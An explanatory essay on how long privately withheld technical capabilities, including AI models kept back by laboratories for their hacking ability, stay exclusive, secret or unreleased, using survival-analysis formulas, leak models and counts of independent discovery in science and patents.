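# How long privately withheld technical capabilities stay unreleased

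## What it means to withhold a capability, and how the withholding ends

A withheld capability is something that a company, laboratory or state agency can already do but has chosen not to sell, publish or share. In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic found that its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, the company decided against general release and gave a few partners access for cyber defence.

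Organizations withheld technical capabilities long before AI. Manufacturers hide processes, armies hide weapons, and intelligence agencies hide flaws they have found in other people's software. Evidence of how long these stay hidden comes from patent records, court cases, surveys of firms, declassified files and, lately, the announcements of AI laboratories. The interval that can be measured differs slightly from one source to the next.

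A developer may still use a capability that it withholds from the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes "unreleased models", which only the developer or almost only the developer can use, from models that a developer uses for privileged internal tasks such as AI research or generating training data. Because a publicly sold model can also do internal work, only unreleased models count as withheld.

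A capability also remains withheld when its holder shares it with a few chosen outsiders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners for Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity. Similarly, under American trade-secret law, a secret remains a secret when its holder reveals it in confidence to employees or licensees, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974).

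### Three clocks

People who ask how long a capability stayed secret may mean any of three periods, all of which start when the first holder has it. The exclusive period ends when a second actor has it too. The time to public availability ends when anyone offers it to the public. The third period ends when outsiders learn that the capability exists, even if they can't buy or reproduce it.

These can fall years apart. Suppose a battery firm works out in 2000 how to make a cell that charges in one minute, and keeps the design secret. A second firm reaches the same design in 2004 and also keeps it secret. In 2011 a court filing in an unrelated dispute mentions the first firm's cell, and in 2018 a third firm starts selling one. The exclusive period lasted four years, outsiders learned of the cell after 11, and the public could buy one after 18. A historian who assumed the exclusive period lasted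 until the product launch would overstate it by 14 years.

The order was different for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Tauschek, 2026), a note for the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed more than 3,000 internal files on 26 March, some of which revealed the model. Outsiders therefore knew of it about a month after staff first had it.

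Depending on what counts as the capability, it became publicly available either on 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began, or later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class for general use, but with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. A version with some of those safeguards lifted went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The public therefore got the general ability in June, but not unrestricted use of the hacking skill that had prompted the withholding.

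The exclusive period is the hardest of the three to date from outside, because a second holder may not disclose that it has the capability. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that rival developer OpenAI was already finalising a similar model on 7 April, also for a small set of companies. (When Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, they withheld the exact dates of discovery.) Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that probes models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. His forecast was about release, so it could have come true even if Anthropic's exclusive period had ended within weeks.

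*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measures how long others took to match GPT-3 after OpenAI published the language model in May 2020. The British laboratory DeepMind had produced a better model seven months later, but no model as good as GPT-3 was available to download until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. Since OpenAI had already described GPT-3 in print, the seven months show how fast a well-informed competitor can follow. A competitor without that description would presumably have needed longer.

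### Five endings

Withholding can end in five ways. The holder may release the capability. A second actor may rediscover it, reaching the same result without learning anything from the first. A second actor may also imitate it, with help from the first holder's products, staff, documents or hints. The secret may leak or be stolen. Finally, a substitute, meaning a different method that does the same job well enough, may make the secret irrelevant even though it is still kept.

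As the court explained in *Kewanee*, American trade-secret law protects a holder against theft and breach of confidence, but not against independent invention, accidental disclosure or reverse engineering, which means working backwards from the finished product to the process. At the time of the ruling, a patent barred even independent inventors from using the method for 17 years, but the holder had to publish it. A firm that chooses secrecy over a patent is therefore relying on its rivals being slow to work out the method themselves.

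In the dispute behind the judgment, such a bet went wrong. Harshaw Chemical began growing synthetic crystals for detecting radiation in 1949, and its first were less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Former employees formed a competitor, Bicron, in August 1969, and by April 1970 Bicron also had a 17-inch crystal, ending Harshaw's exclusive period after roughly four years. Bicron had taken eight months to do what took Harshaw 17 years, and the appeals court thought it evident that the former employees had appropriated Harshaw's secret processes. The trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 trade secrets Harshaw claimed, until those secrets became public or the employees got them from someone entitled to pass them on.

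Bicron's eight months are almost no guide to how soon a firm without Harshaw's former staff would have grown the same crystal. Rediscovery and imitation take different amounts of time, so a figure for one is a poor estimate of the other. Leaks and imitation are also hard to separate in practice, since employees who leave with knowledge of a process both leak it and make it possible to imitate.

Release by the holder stops all three clocks, but other endings may stop only some of them, or none. Rediscovery ends the exclusive period, but the public may learn nothing if the second actor also keeps quiet. A spy who steals the full method also ends the exclusive period and has every reason not to mention it. A leak to the newspapers can reveal that a capability exists without giving anyone the means to reproduce it. A substitute need not stop any of the clocks. If someone had found a cheaper way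 to detect radiation without large crystals, Harshaw's process could have remained secret for decades and been worth very little.

### Why holders hold back

Profit is the usual motive for withholding a capability. The judgment that WIPO publishes defines a trade secret as information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it. A holder with this motive keeps the secret as long as secrecy earns more than selling, licensing or patenting it would. That period can be much longer for a process hidden inside a factory than for a product that any customer can take apart.

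AI developers face a similar choice. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes one researcher who expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell only cheaper models trained to reproduce its abilities, because selling the large one would be uneconomic and would let rivals copy it in the same way. Of the 20 participants in that study who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Participants also named the money to be made from release, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting as pressures against withholding. These answers reflect the expectations of a small group and don't show what companies actually do.

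A firm may also hold back a new invention to protect an older product that the invention would undercut. That reason disappears once a competitor has something similar, because the firm will lose the old sales anyway and does better to launch. The firm's release and the rival's discovery then fall close together, and a release forced by competition will look voluntary in a record of launch dates.

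Military holders have reason to conceal that a weapon or code-breaking method even exists, because an enemy who learns of it can start on a countermeasure. Unlike companies, they do not need customers. A state can also imprison people who leak, while a company can usually only sue them. Military secrets are therefore likely to last longer than commercial ones, at least where the state's rivals are not working on the same problem with equal resources.

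A holder who worries about misuse wants to keep the capability from attackers but also wants defenders to prepare, which they cannot do if they have never heard of it. Graham told Axios that the security industry needed to understand that such capabilities might come soon. An announcement like this deliberately stops the third clock. Competitors also learn from it that the capability is possible, which probably shortens the exclusive period.

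This motive usually also comes with a condition for release. Anthropic wrote in April that it eventually wanted users to deploy Mythos-class models at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. How long the withholding lasts then depends on how fast the safeguards improve and how strictly the holder judges them. No outside body set the standard, and Anthropic said that even its own safety policy had not required it to withhold the models.

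Motives for withholding a capability can also change while it is still secret. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described arguments over whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety. The outcome of these arguments would change how long the models are likely to be withheld, even though the technology is the same.

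### Rates, medians and unfinished cases

A forecast of how long a secret will last can start from how long similar secrets have lasted. A base rate is how often or how quickly something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Harshaw's process belongs both to the class of industrial processes that many employees know and to the class of inventions that took more than a decade to develop. The two classes might have quite different base rates, so the forecast could depend heavily on which one is used.

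The calculation uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until a patient dies or relapses. Here, the event is the end of the secret. The usual summary is the median time, which Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha (2020), in *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)*, define as the interval in which the event occurs in half of the participants. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, point out that survival times typically include many early events and relatively few late ones. The median suits such data better than the average, which a handful of very long-lived cases can raise far above the typical time.

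Some cases will not have ended when data collection stops. For these censored cases, the analyst knows only a minimum length. *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting patients' survival, warns that dropping them can bias the result. In an invented example, an analyst follows ten secrets for ten years. Six end, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years, and four remain intact. The median of the six finished cases is three and a half years. The median of all ten is six years, because half have ended by year 6. Dropping the unfinished cases therefore lowers the median by more than 40 per cent.

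Outsiders also do not know how many capabilities firms and states are withholding, whereas a doctor knows how many patients entered a study. A secret that has never come to light is missing from the data, so researchers cannot assign it even a minimum length. Collections of known secrets therefore over-represent the ones that ended.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a secret still intact ends now. *A Bayesian Survival Analysis on Long COVID and Non-Long COVID Patients* gives the standard formal version. Let T be the time at which the event happens, f(t) its probability density, and S(t) the probability that T is greater than t, which for secrets is the share still intact after t years. The hazard is then

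h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

In the simplest case the hazard is a constant, λ. Each year then removes the same proportion of whatever secrets remain, just as radioactive decay removes the same proportion of atoms, and the share still secret after t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

Setting this share equal to one half and solving for t gives the median time, ln 2/λ, or about 0.69 divided by λ.

If each secret has a 10 per cent chance of ending in any given year, 90 per cent survive the first year. The hazard rate λ is therefore −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the median duration is 0.693/0.105, or about 6.6 years. About 59 per cent of such secrets are intact after five years, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. The average duration is about nine and a half years, well above the median, because a few secrets last very long.

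With a constant hazard, the best estimate of λ is the number of endings divided by the total years of secrecy observed, including those from censored cases. The ten invented secrets had six endings in 64 years (24 from the finished cases and 40 from the unfinished ones), which gives a λ of about 0.094 and a median of 7.4 years. Counting gave a median of six years instead, because the formula fits a smooth curve to ten irregular cases.

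The same arithmetic applies to Graham's forecast. If the median time until another company releases a comparable model is a year, the middle of the forecast range, λ is about 0.69. This gives an even chance of release in any one year, and the hazard is between six and seven times that in the 10 per cent example.

If the five endings occur independently, the total hazard rate is the sum of their separate rates, so a laboratory that stops every leak still faces rediscovery at the same rate as before.

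If the hazard is constant, a secret that has already lasted ten years has the same median time remaining as one that began today, 6.6 years in the example. This is plausible if secrets end through accidents, such as a careless employee or a stolen laptop, but much less plausible if they end through rediscovery, because the hazard should rise as advances in the surrounding science bring rivals closer every year.

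## Theoretical models of how long a secret lasts

The hazards of independent risks add up because the chance that a secret survives all of them is the product of the chances that it survives each one, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. With constant hazards λ1, λ2 and so on, the share of secrets still intact after t years is

S(t) = e^(−(λ1 + λ2 + …)t).

The largest of the separate hazards has the most effect on how long a secret lasts. Suppose a firm's process has a hazard of 0.02 a year from leaks, 0.05 from independent rediscovery and 0.50 from imitation by competitors who buy the product and take it apart. The total is 0.57, which gives a median of about 15 months. Imitation would end the secret in 88 per cent of cases, because each route's chance of happening first is proportional to its hazard. Stopping every leak would add about two weeks to the median, while halving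 the hazard from imitation would add 11 months.

Rivals' hazards add up in the same way. A single rival with a 5.7 per cent chance of success each year (the rate that the research organisation RAND estimated for software flaws) has a hazard of 0.059 and would take a median of nearly 12 years. Ten such rivals have a combined hazard of 0.59, and the median time until one of them succeeds falls to about 14 months. With a hundred rivals, it falls to six weeks. Adding a second rival takes almost six years off the median, but adding an eleventh takes off less than six weeks, so miscounting rivals by one matters much more when there are few of them.

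### Hazards that rise and hazards that seem to fall

These figures assume that each rival's chances stay the same from year to year. Those chances will improve if the necessary background knowledge spreads or computing power gets cheaper. If the single rival's hazard starts at 0.059 and doubles every year, the median drops from nearly 12 years to 3.2. For a secret that has already lasted three years, the median time remaining is then about one year, whereas under a constant hazard it would still be nearly 12.

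The hazard may currently be rising for hacking skill. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, because AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and easier to mount. The letter gives no rate, and the firms behind it have products to sell in this market.

Assuming a constant hazard can also cause errors in the opposite direction. In a set of secrets, half might be easy, with a 50 per cent chance of ending each year, and half hard, with a 2 per cent chance. In the first year, 26 per cent of the set would end. In the second year, 18 per cent of the remainder would end, and in the sixth, less than 4 per cent. The rate falls because the easy secrets tend to end first, leaving mostly hard ones, although each secret's yearly chance of ending stays the same. An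 analyst who assumed that the first year's rate would continue would expect 5 per cent of the set to be intact after ten years, but the true share would be 41 per cent.

Searches for software flaws show this pattern. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the rate at which searchers find new flaws in a program as

R = C·t^(−α),

where C is roughly the starting rate and α measures how quickly the remaining flaws get harder to find. For people competing for rewards, α was about 0.4, so ten times as far into the search they still found flaws at 40 per cent of the earlier rate. For a simple automated method that feeds programs randomly altered inputs, α was between 2 and 4, and the rate would fall to 1 per cent or less. A flaw that has survived years of searching is therefore probably a hard one, at least for the methods used so far. A new method can make it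 easy again.

The Weibull distribution is commonly used to test whether a hazard rises or falls over time. The hazard is constant if its shape parameter, k, is 1, rises if k is greater and falls if k is smaller. Lohn and Jackson fitted it to the time developers took to write fixes for flaws that were already public, and got a k of 0.57. They concluded that developers prefer to work on recent flaws, but a mixture of easy and hard fixes would produce much the same curve even if developers ignored the age of flaws. Similarly, a low rate of endings among old secrets does not mean that keeping a secret for longer makes it safer, because the secrets that were hardest to keep may already have ended.

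### Rivals on the same path

Ten rivals provide ten separate chances of rediscovery only if their successes are independent. Often they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and wait for the same equipment. Suppose a holder found a process by accident, and its rivals cannot find it until a certain instrument goes on sale, after which they can all find it quickly. If the instrument has a 5.7 per cent chance of going on sale each year, the median exclusive period is about 12 years, whether there is one rival or ten. When that period ends, all ten rivals may have the process within months.

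If the holder succeeded because an instrument it needed had just gone on sale, rivals can buy the instrument too, and the exclusive period may last only weeks. Because that period is measured from the first holder's success, its expected length depends heavily on whether the success came from luck or from an advance that everyone shares.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs appeared about four hours apart and share some similar ideas but differ at key steps. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat higher minimum for the size of the computation than OpenAI's.

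If OpenAI had been working independently, with a constant hazard and a median time to completion of ten years, it would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finishing within a day of Anthropic. A shared cause, such as models reaching the necessary ability at about the same time, is far more plausible. But these are publication dates, and a laboratory with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish quickly when a competitor does, so the discoveries themselves may have been weeks apart.

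### Leaks from large groups

Leaks depend mainly on the holder's own people. To test whether large conspiracies could stay hidden, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, treated everyone who knows a secret as a small, independent risk. His formula for a group of constant size is

L(t) = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

L(t) is the chance that the secret is out by year t, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year. φ is the chance that at least one of them gives it away in that year.

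Grimes estimated p from three exposed cases: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated after penicillin was known to work; and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p.

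| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest figure, roughly four leaks per million person-years, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For 5,000 people, this makes φ about 0.020, with an 18 per cent chance of exposure within ten years and a median time to exposure of 34 years. With the FBI figure, exposure within ten years is almost certain and the median is just under one year. The model is therefore of little use for forecasting without some way to choose p.

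Critics raised two objections to the data behind p. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the headcounts were guesses. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the NSA, but the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, p was a hundred times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that the sample contains only exposed secrets, which would make p too high. Grimes had acknowledged this possible bias but thought that his generous headcounts more than offset it. He may be right, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets are still intact.

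Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed the three cases had come across the wrongdoing and objected to it, and were not conspirators themselves. Hagen replies that they did at least work for the institutions concerned, but adds that the number of employees who could find out has little to do with the size of the agency.

Grimes's model also contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as members die, the chance that the secret had already come out eventually went down. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. The formula had applied the hazard at the end of the period to the whole period. Within weeks, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced tφ with the hazard accumulated over time, ∫φ(t)dt. The results for groups of constant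 size, including the 18 per cent above, did not change.

The corrected formula still has a flaw that matters for very large groups. φ is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, but the formula uses it as a yearly hazard, which can. As a result, the formula never gives less than three years for exposure to become 95 per cent likely, however many people know the secret. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, worked in weeks instead of years and got 45 weeks for a group of 886,640 drug-company employees. The yearly version gives just over three years for the same people and almost the same leak rate. Adding up the individual hazards, as is done for rivals, avoids the problem and gives about 43 weeks. For 5,000 people, all three methods give almost the same result.

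Even a reliable p from these cases would be hard to apply to technical secrets. The three whistleblowers wanted to expose wrongdoing. An engineer who knows how to run a furnace has no such motive, but may take the knowledge to a better-paid job. Some leaks also reveal only that a capability may exist. In *Every call*, published on 27 November 2026, Aaronson described "endless rumors" about what AI laboratories might have found, including ways to break cryptography in current use. Eight days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses.

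### What an announcement does to the hazard

Learning that something is possible can greatly help a rival. Suppose a research project would cost $10 million and bring in $50 million if it worked. A rival that puts the chance of success at 10 per cent expects $5 million back and does not start. Once another firm announces success, the rival might raise its estimate to 90 per cent and expect $45 million. It now has a reason to start, even though the technical problem is as hard as before.

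The simplest way to model this is as a jump in the hazard on the day of the announcement. If the hazard is λ until year a and m times as high afterwards, the share of secrets still exclusive at a later time t is

S(t) = e^(−λa − mλ(t − a)).

If the hazard of losing exclusivity is 0.1 a year and rises to 0.5 when the holder makes an announcement after two years, the median exclusive period is three years, compared with 6.9 years without the announcement. For a holder who still has exclusivity on the day of the announcement, announcing cuts the median time remaining from 6.9 years to 1.4.

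The fivefold jump in the hazard is an invented figure. The real increase after an announcement could be very large if rivals had doubted that the capability was possible, but small if they were already convinced and lacked only the equipment. The hazard would probably rise over some months rather than in a day, because rivals need time to hire people and buy equipment. Any detail about the method would raise it further by narrowing their search.

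In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Any laboratory with a strong model could then see that such a search was worth trying. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had separately found further weaknesses "in recent months". Without the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot tell whether the July announcement prompted OpenAI's search or came after it had begun.

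### Several silent holders

In the December case, exclusivity ended but the public got nothing, because both companies restricted access to their findings and kept their methods secret. There could be other holders, since the companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

Suppose there are n rivals, each with hazard λ, and each publishes what it finds with probability q. If the first holder never releases the capability, the chance that it is still not public after t years is

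[1 − q(1 − e^(−λt))]^n.

With ten rivals at the 5.7 per cent rate, the median exclusive period is 14 months whatever the value of q. The median time to public availability is also 14 months if every finder publishes, but it rises to about two and a half years if half of them do and to 19 years if only one in ten does. In the last case, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten would ever publish.

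A holder therefore learns little from seeing no rival publications. If there are ten rivals, of whom one in ten would publish, the holder has a 50 per cent chance of still being the only one with the capability after 14 months. Finding nothing in the public record raises that chance to 53 per cent.

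## Counts of independent discovery in science and patents

To use these formulas, a forecaster needs a realistic estimate of the annual chance that someone rediscovers a result. Most of the data come from science and patents, where people record who found what and when. The best-known early evidence is Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five men with a claim to the steamboat and at least six with a claim to the electric railway. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the necessary knowledge is in place, and does not depend on any one inventor.

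The sociologist Robert Merton called independent multiple discoveries "extraordinarily frequent and typical" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton thought that discoveries made by only one scientist were the ones that needed explaining, and that someone else would have made most of them if the first discoverer had not published. Part of his evidence was how much scientists worried about being first, since they would have little reason to worry if nobody else was close.

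Even if Merton was right, a list of independent discoveries does not show how often they happen. Ogburn and Thomas did not count the discoveries that only one person made, so their 148 cases could be a large share of all discoveries or a tiny one. Merton noted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if fewer people worked on a problem, its discovery might become "anything but inevitable" within a given period. The lists also use broad labels. The five steamboats, for example, were different machines, and a rival who builds a different steamboat has found a substitute without rediscovering how the first one works.

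### Counts that include the single discoveries

*Competition in Science* (Hagstrom 1974) reports a 1966 survey of 1,947 American academic scientists. More than 60 per cent said that another scientist had at some point beaten them to publishing a discovery, but only 1.2 per cent said that this had already happened with their current project. The economist Matt Clancy uses the second figure, which is more informative, in *How common is independent discovery?*. He assumes that the scientists were halfway through their projects on average, and so estimates the risk over a whole project at about 2.5 per cent.

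The two answers are compatible. At 2.5 per cent per project, a scientist who worked on 39 projects would have a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one race. The true risk may be somewhat higher, because scientists would not have called a project current if they had abandoned it after losing.

Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has much better records. Journals require teams to deposit each structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database keeps the deposit confidential until release, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) could therefore identify when two teams had finished the same work without access to each other's results, even if the losing team never published.

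Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, just under 5 per cent were in such a race, and a project's chance of losing one was 2.9 per cent. In one, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited a nearly identical structure on 3 April. Irvine's structure became public in June, but if the team had kept it secret, its exclusive period would have lasted only the week until Leiden's deposit.

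Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication of a very promising project. Their average guess was 27 per cent, but the actual figure for comparable projects was about 8 per cent. The respondents may have been thinking of looser overlap than the database can detect. Still, the gap weakens Merton's argument from scientists' worries and suggests that people who hold a secret may overestimate how close their rivals are.

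Counts from other fields depend more on how the researchers define a match. Clancy describes a study by Painter and colleagues (2020) of technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of 3,488 new words that reappeared in a later year, 197, or 5.6 per cent, had appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible. The use of the same new word is also weak evidence that two papers report the same discovery.

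Bikard (2020) found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cited side by side in the same brackets, fewer than four pairs for every 10,000 papers in the PubMed database. This count is a minimum because a pair could qualify only if both papers had at least five citations and at least three papers with accessible text cited them together. Clancy does not know how many papers could have met those conditions. Hill and Stein add that the method misses races in which one team got nearly all the citations or the other gave up.

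### Patents

Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two parties claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02 per cent.

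That is about a hundredth of the rate in the better scientific counts, but the two measure different things. An interference decision required two inventors to apply for patents, claim substantially the same invention and pursue the dispute. Counts of these decisions therefore omit inventors who gave up after seeing a rival's patent or who kept their methods secret.

Rejected patent applications show more overlap. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) examined 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of them when rejecting an application filed between 2008 and 2017 for lack of novelty. Many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims. Clancy uses other patent data to estimate that at most 57 per cent of such rejections ended the whole application. That would mean later applicants reinvented up to 8 per cent of patented inventions in a decade,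 or about 0.8 per cent a year.

Clancy acknowledges that the 8 per cent could be too high or too low. Some applicants may have read the earlier patent and tried to claim a variation, which would be imitation. But people who found their idea already patented would usually have stopped before applying. A withheld capability has no public record, so they would carry on and perhaps succeed.

In 2000 the American patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them confidential until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that earlier publication cut the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. Most of the overlap therefore continued even when applicants could have looked up the earlier invention. Either they did not look or they hoped to work around it, so patent overlap is a poor measure of how often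 people rediscover inventions that are kept secret.

### From a count to a yearly chance

Clancy uses a thought experiment to turn the scientific counts into a forecast. A researcher drops an idea that would have taken a year to develop and publish, with a 2 to 3 per cent chance that someone else published it first. If that chance stays the same each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody else has published the idea after 20 years. If the project would have taken two years, the 2 to 3 per cent risk covers two years instead of one, and the chance that nobody else has published after 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. The calculation also applies to secrets, because rivals who hear nothing of a finished result are in the same position as if the idea had been dropped.

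The protein figure of 2.9 per cent covers only the wait between deposit and release, not a full year. If that wait averages four months, the risk of independent discovery is about 8.5 per cent a year, and at that rate only 17 per cent of results would still not have been found by anyone else after 20 years. The annual risk would be 5.7 per cent if the wait averaged six months, and 16 per cent if it averaged two.

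A yearly chance of 8.5 per cent may also be too high, because rival teams seem to finish close together. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected their x-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's became public. This stage typically lasts one to two years, several times as long as the wait for release. If the chance of being beaten were constant over time, it should contain several times as many lost races. Hill and Stein had usable data on 1,778, less than twice the 979 in the later stage. Combining the two stages gives roughly 4 per cent a year. This is probably too low, since teams that gave up before depositing do not appear in the database.

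The table shows what each rate would imply if it stayed constant.

| Basis for the rate | Chance of rediscovery per year | Still unfound after 20 years | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later patent rejections | 0.8% | 85% | 86 years |
| Scientific papers, Clancy's low figure | 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| Scientific papers, Clancy's high figure | 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| Protein structures, data collection to release | 4% | 44% | 17 years |
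| Protein structures, deposit to release | 8.5% | 17% | 8 years |
| Important ideas, Clancy's assumption | 10% | 12% | 7 years |

Both protein rates include many structures that closely resemble ones already in the database. First-of-their-kind structures are a better comparison for a capability that nobody else has. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that 7 per cent of these were in a race, meaning that a second team had finished before the first structure became public, compared with 3 per cent in the full sample. If the 7 per cent built up over four months and the hazard stayed constant, the median exclusive period would be just over three years. The actual median would probably be longer, because the rivals closest to finishing would do so early, leaving only those further behind.

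None of these studies followed an unpublished result for 20 years. The patent rejections cover about a decade, and the scientific studies observed rivals for a couple of years at most, so all the 20-year figures extrapolate from a rate measured over a shorter period. Clancy notes that the chance of rediscovery could rise as knowledge in the field accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other questions.

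### Why important ideas have more finders

Some ideas are much easier to discover independently than others, and an average rate hides these differences. Someone withholding an idea needs to know how easily others could discover that particular idea.

Several counts indicate that important ideas are rediscovered more often than others. Hill and Stein report that protein structures in races averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. Clancy notes that in the patent data, examiners more often rejected later applications because of patents that were valuable by other measures, such as whether the owner kept paying the renewal fees.

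Citations come after the discovery, so they could partly reflect the attention that a race attracts. To avoid this, Hill and Stein predicted each structure's citations from facts available before anyone had solved it, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures with the highest predicted citations were in races more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 6 per cent for those with the lowest.

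This difference is smaller than the one Clancy supposes, in which an important idea might have an illustrative 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for an ordinary one. The real difference could still be that large. The predictions accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in papers' citation rank, so some structures in the promising group were unimportant and some in the other group were important. This mixing would make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

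Most withheld capabilities are probably among the important ideas. Secrecy costs money in security and lost sales, so a holder has little reason to pay for it unless the capability seems valuable or dangerous. Rivals in the same field can often see that a capability would be valuable before they know how to achieve it. Every intelligence agency would like to break the ciphers its targets use, and specialists had wanted to settle whether VP ≠ VNP for decades before two AI companies published proofs on the same day.

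Clancy distinguishes such goals from ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered. Few people look for those ideas, so if the first finder keeps quiet, a second may not appear for a very long time. A firm that discovers a useful process by accident might consider it extremely valuable and still have no rivals looking for it. A holder can judge whether rivals are likely to be looking partly by asking whether an outsider would have listed the capability as a goal before anyone had achieved it.

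An important problem attracts rivals only if they have the means to compete. Many university teams had the skill and access to an x-ray source needed to solve a protein structure. If a capability requires a factory or a very large computer, only two or three groups may be able to develop it, however many people want it.

### Science divided by war and politics

Long-term evidence is scarce because the people best able to rediscover a published result usually hear about it before they could. In the protein data, teams that lost a race before finishing their own structure were more likely to use a technique that builds on an existing structure, so some work that began independently became imitation. Political divisions have occasionally kept scientists from learning of each other's results for longer.

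During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences largely stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), whose work Clancy summarises, found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. They also compared paper titles, translated into English, to see whether the two sides were working on similar subjects. Before the war, American papers were about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American ones. The similarity between the two sides' papers then fell every year until the war ended, and did not fully recover afterwards.

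If important discoveries were inevitable, as Ogburn and Thomas supposed, one might expect the two sides to have kept working on the same subjects. Their divergence suggests that scientists choose subjects partly by following one another's work. A laboratory that publishes nothing may therefore have fewer rivals over time, because outsiders who cannot see its results follow other leads. But the titles show only what people worked on, not how many discoveries on one side remained unknown to the other.

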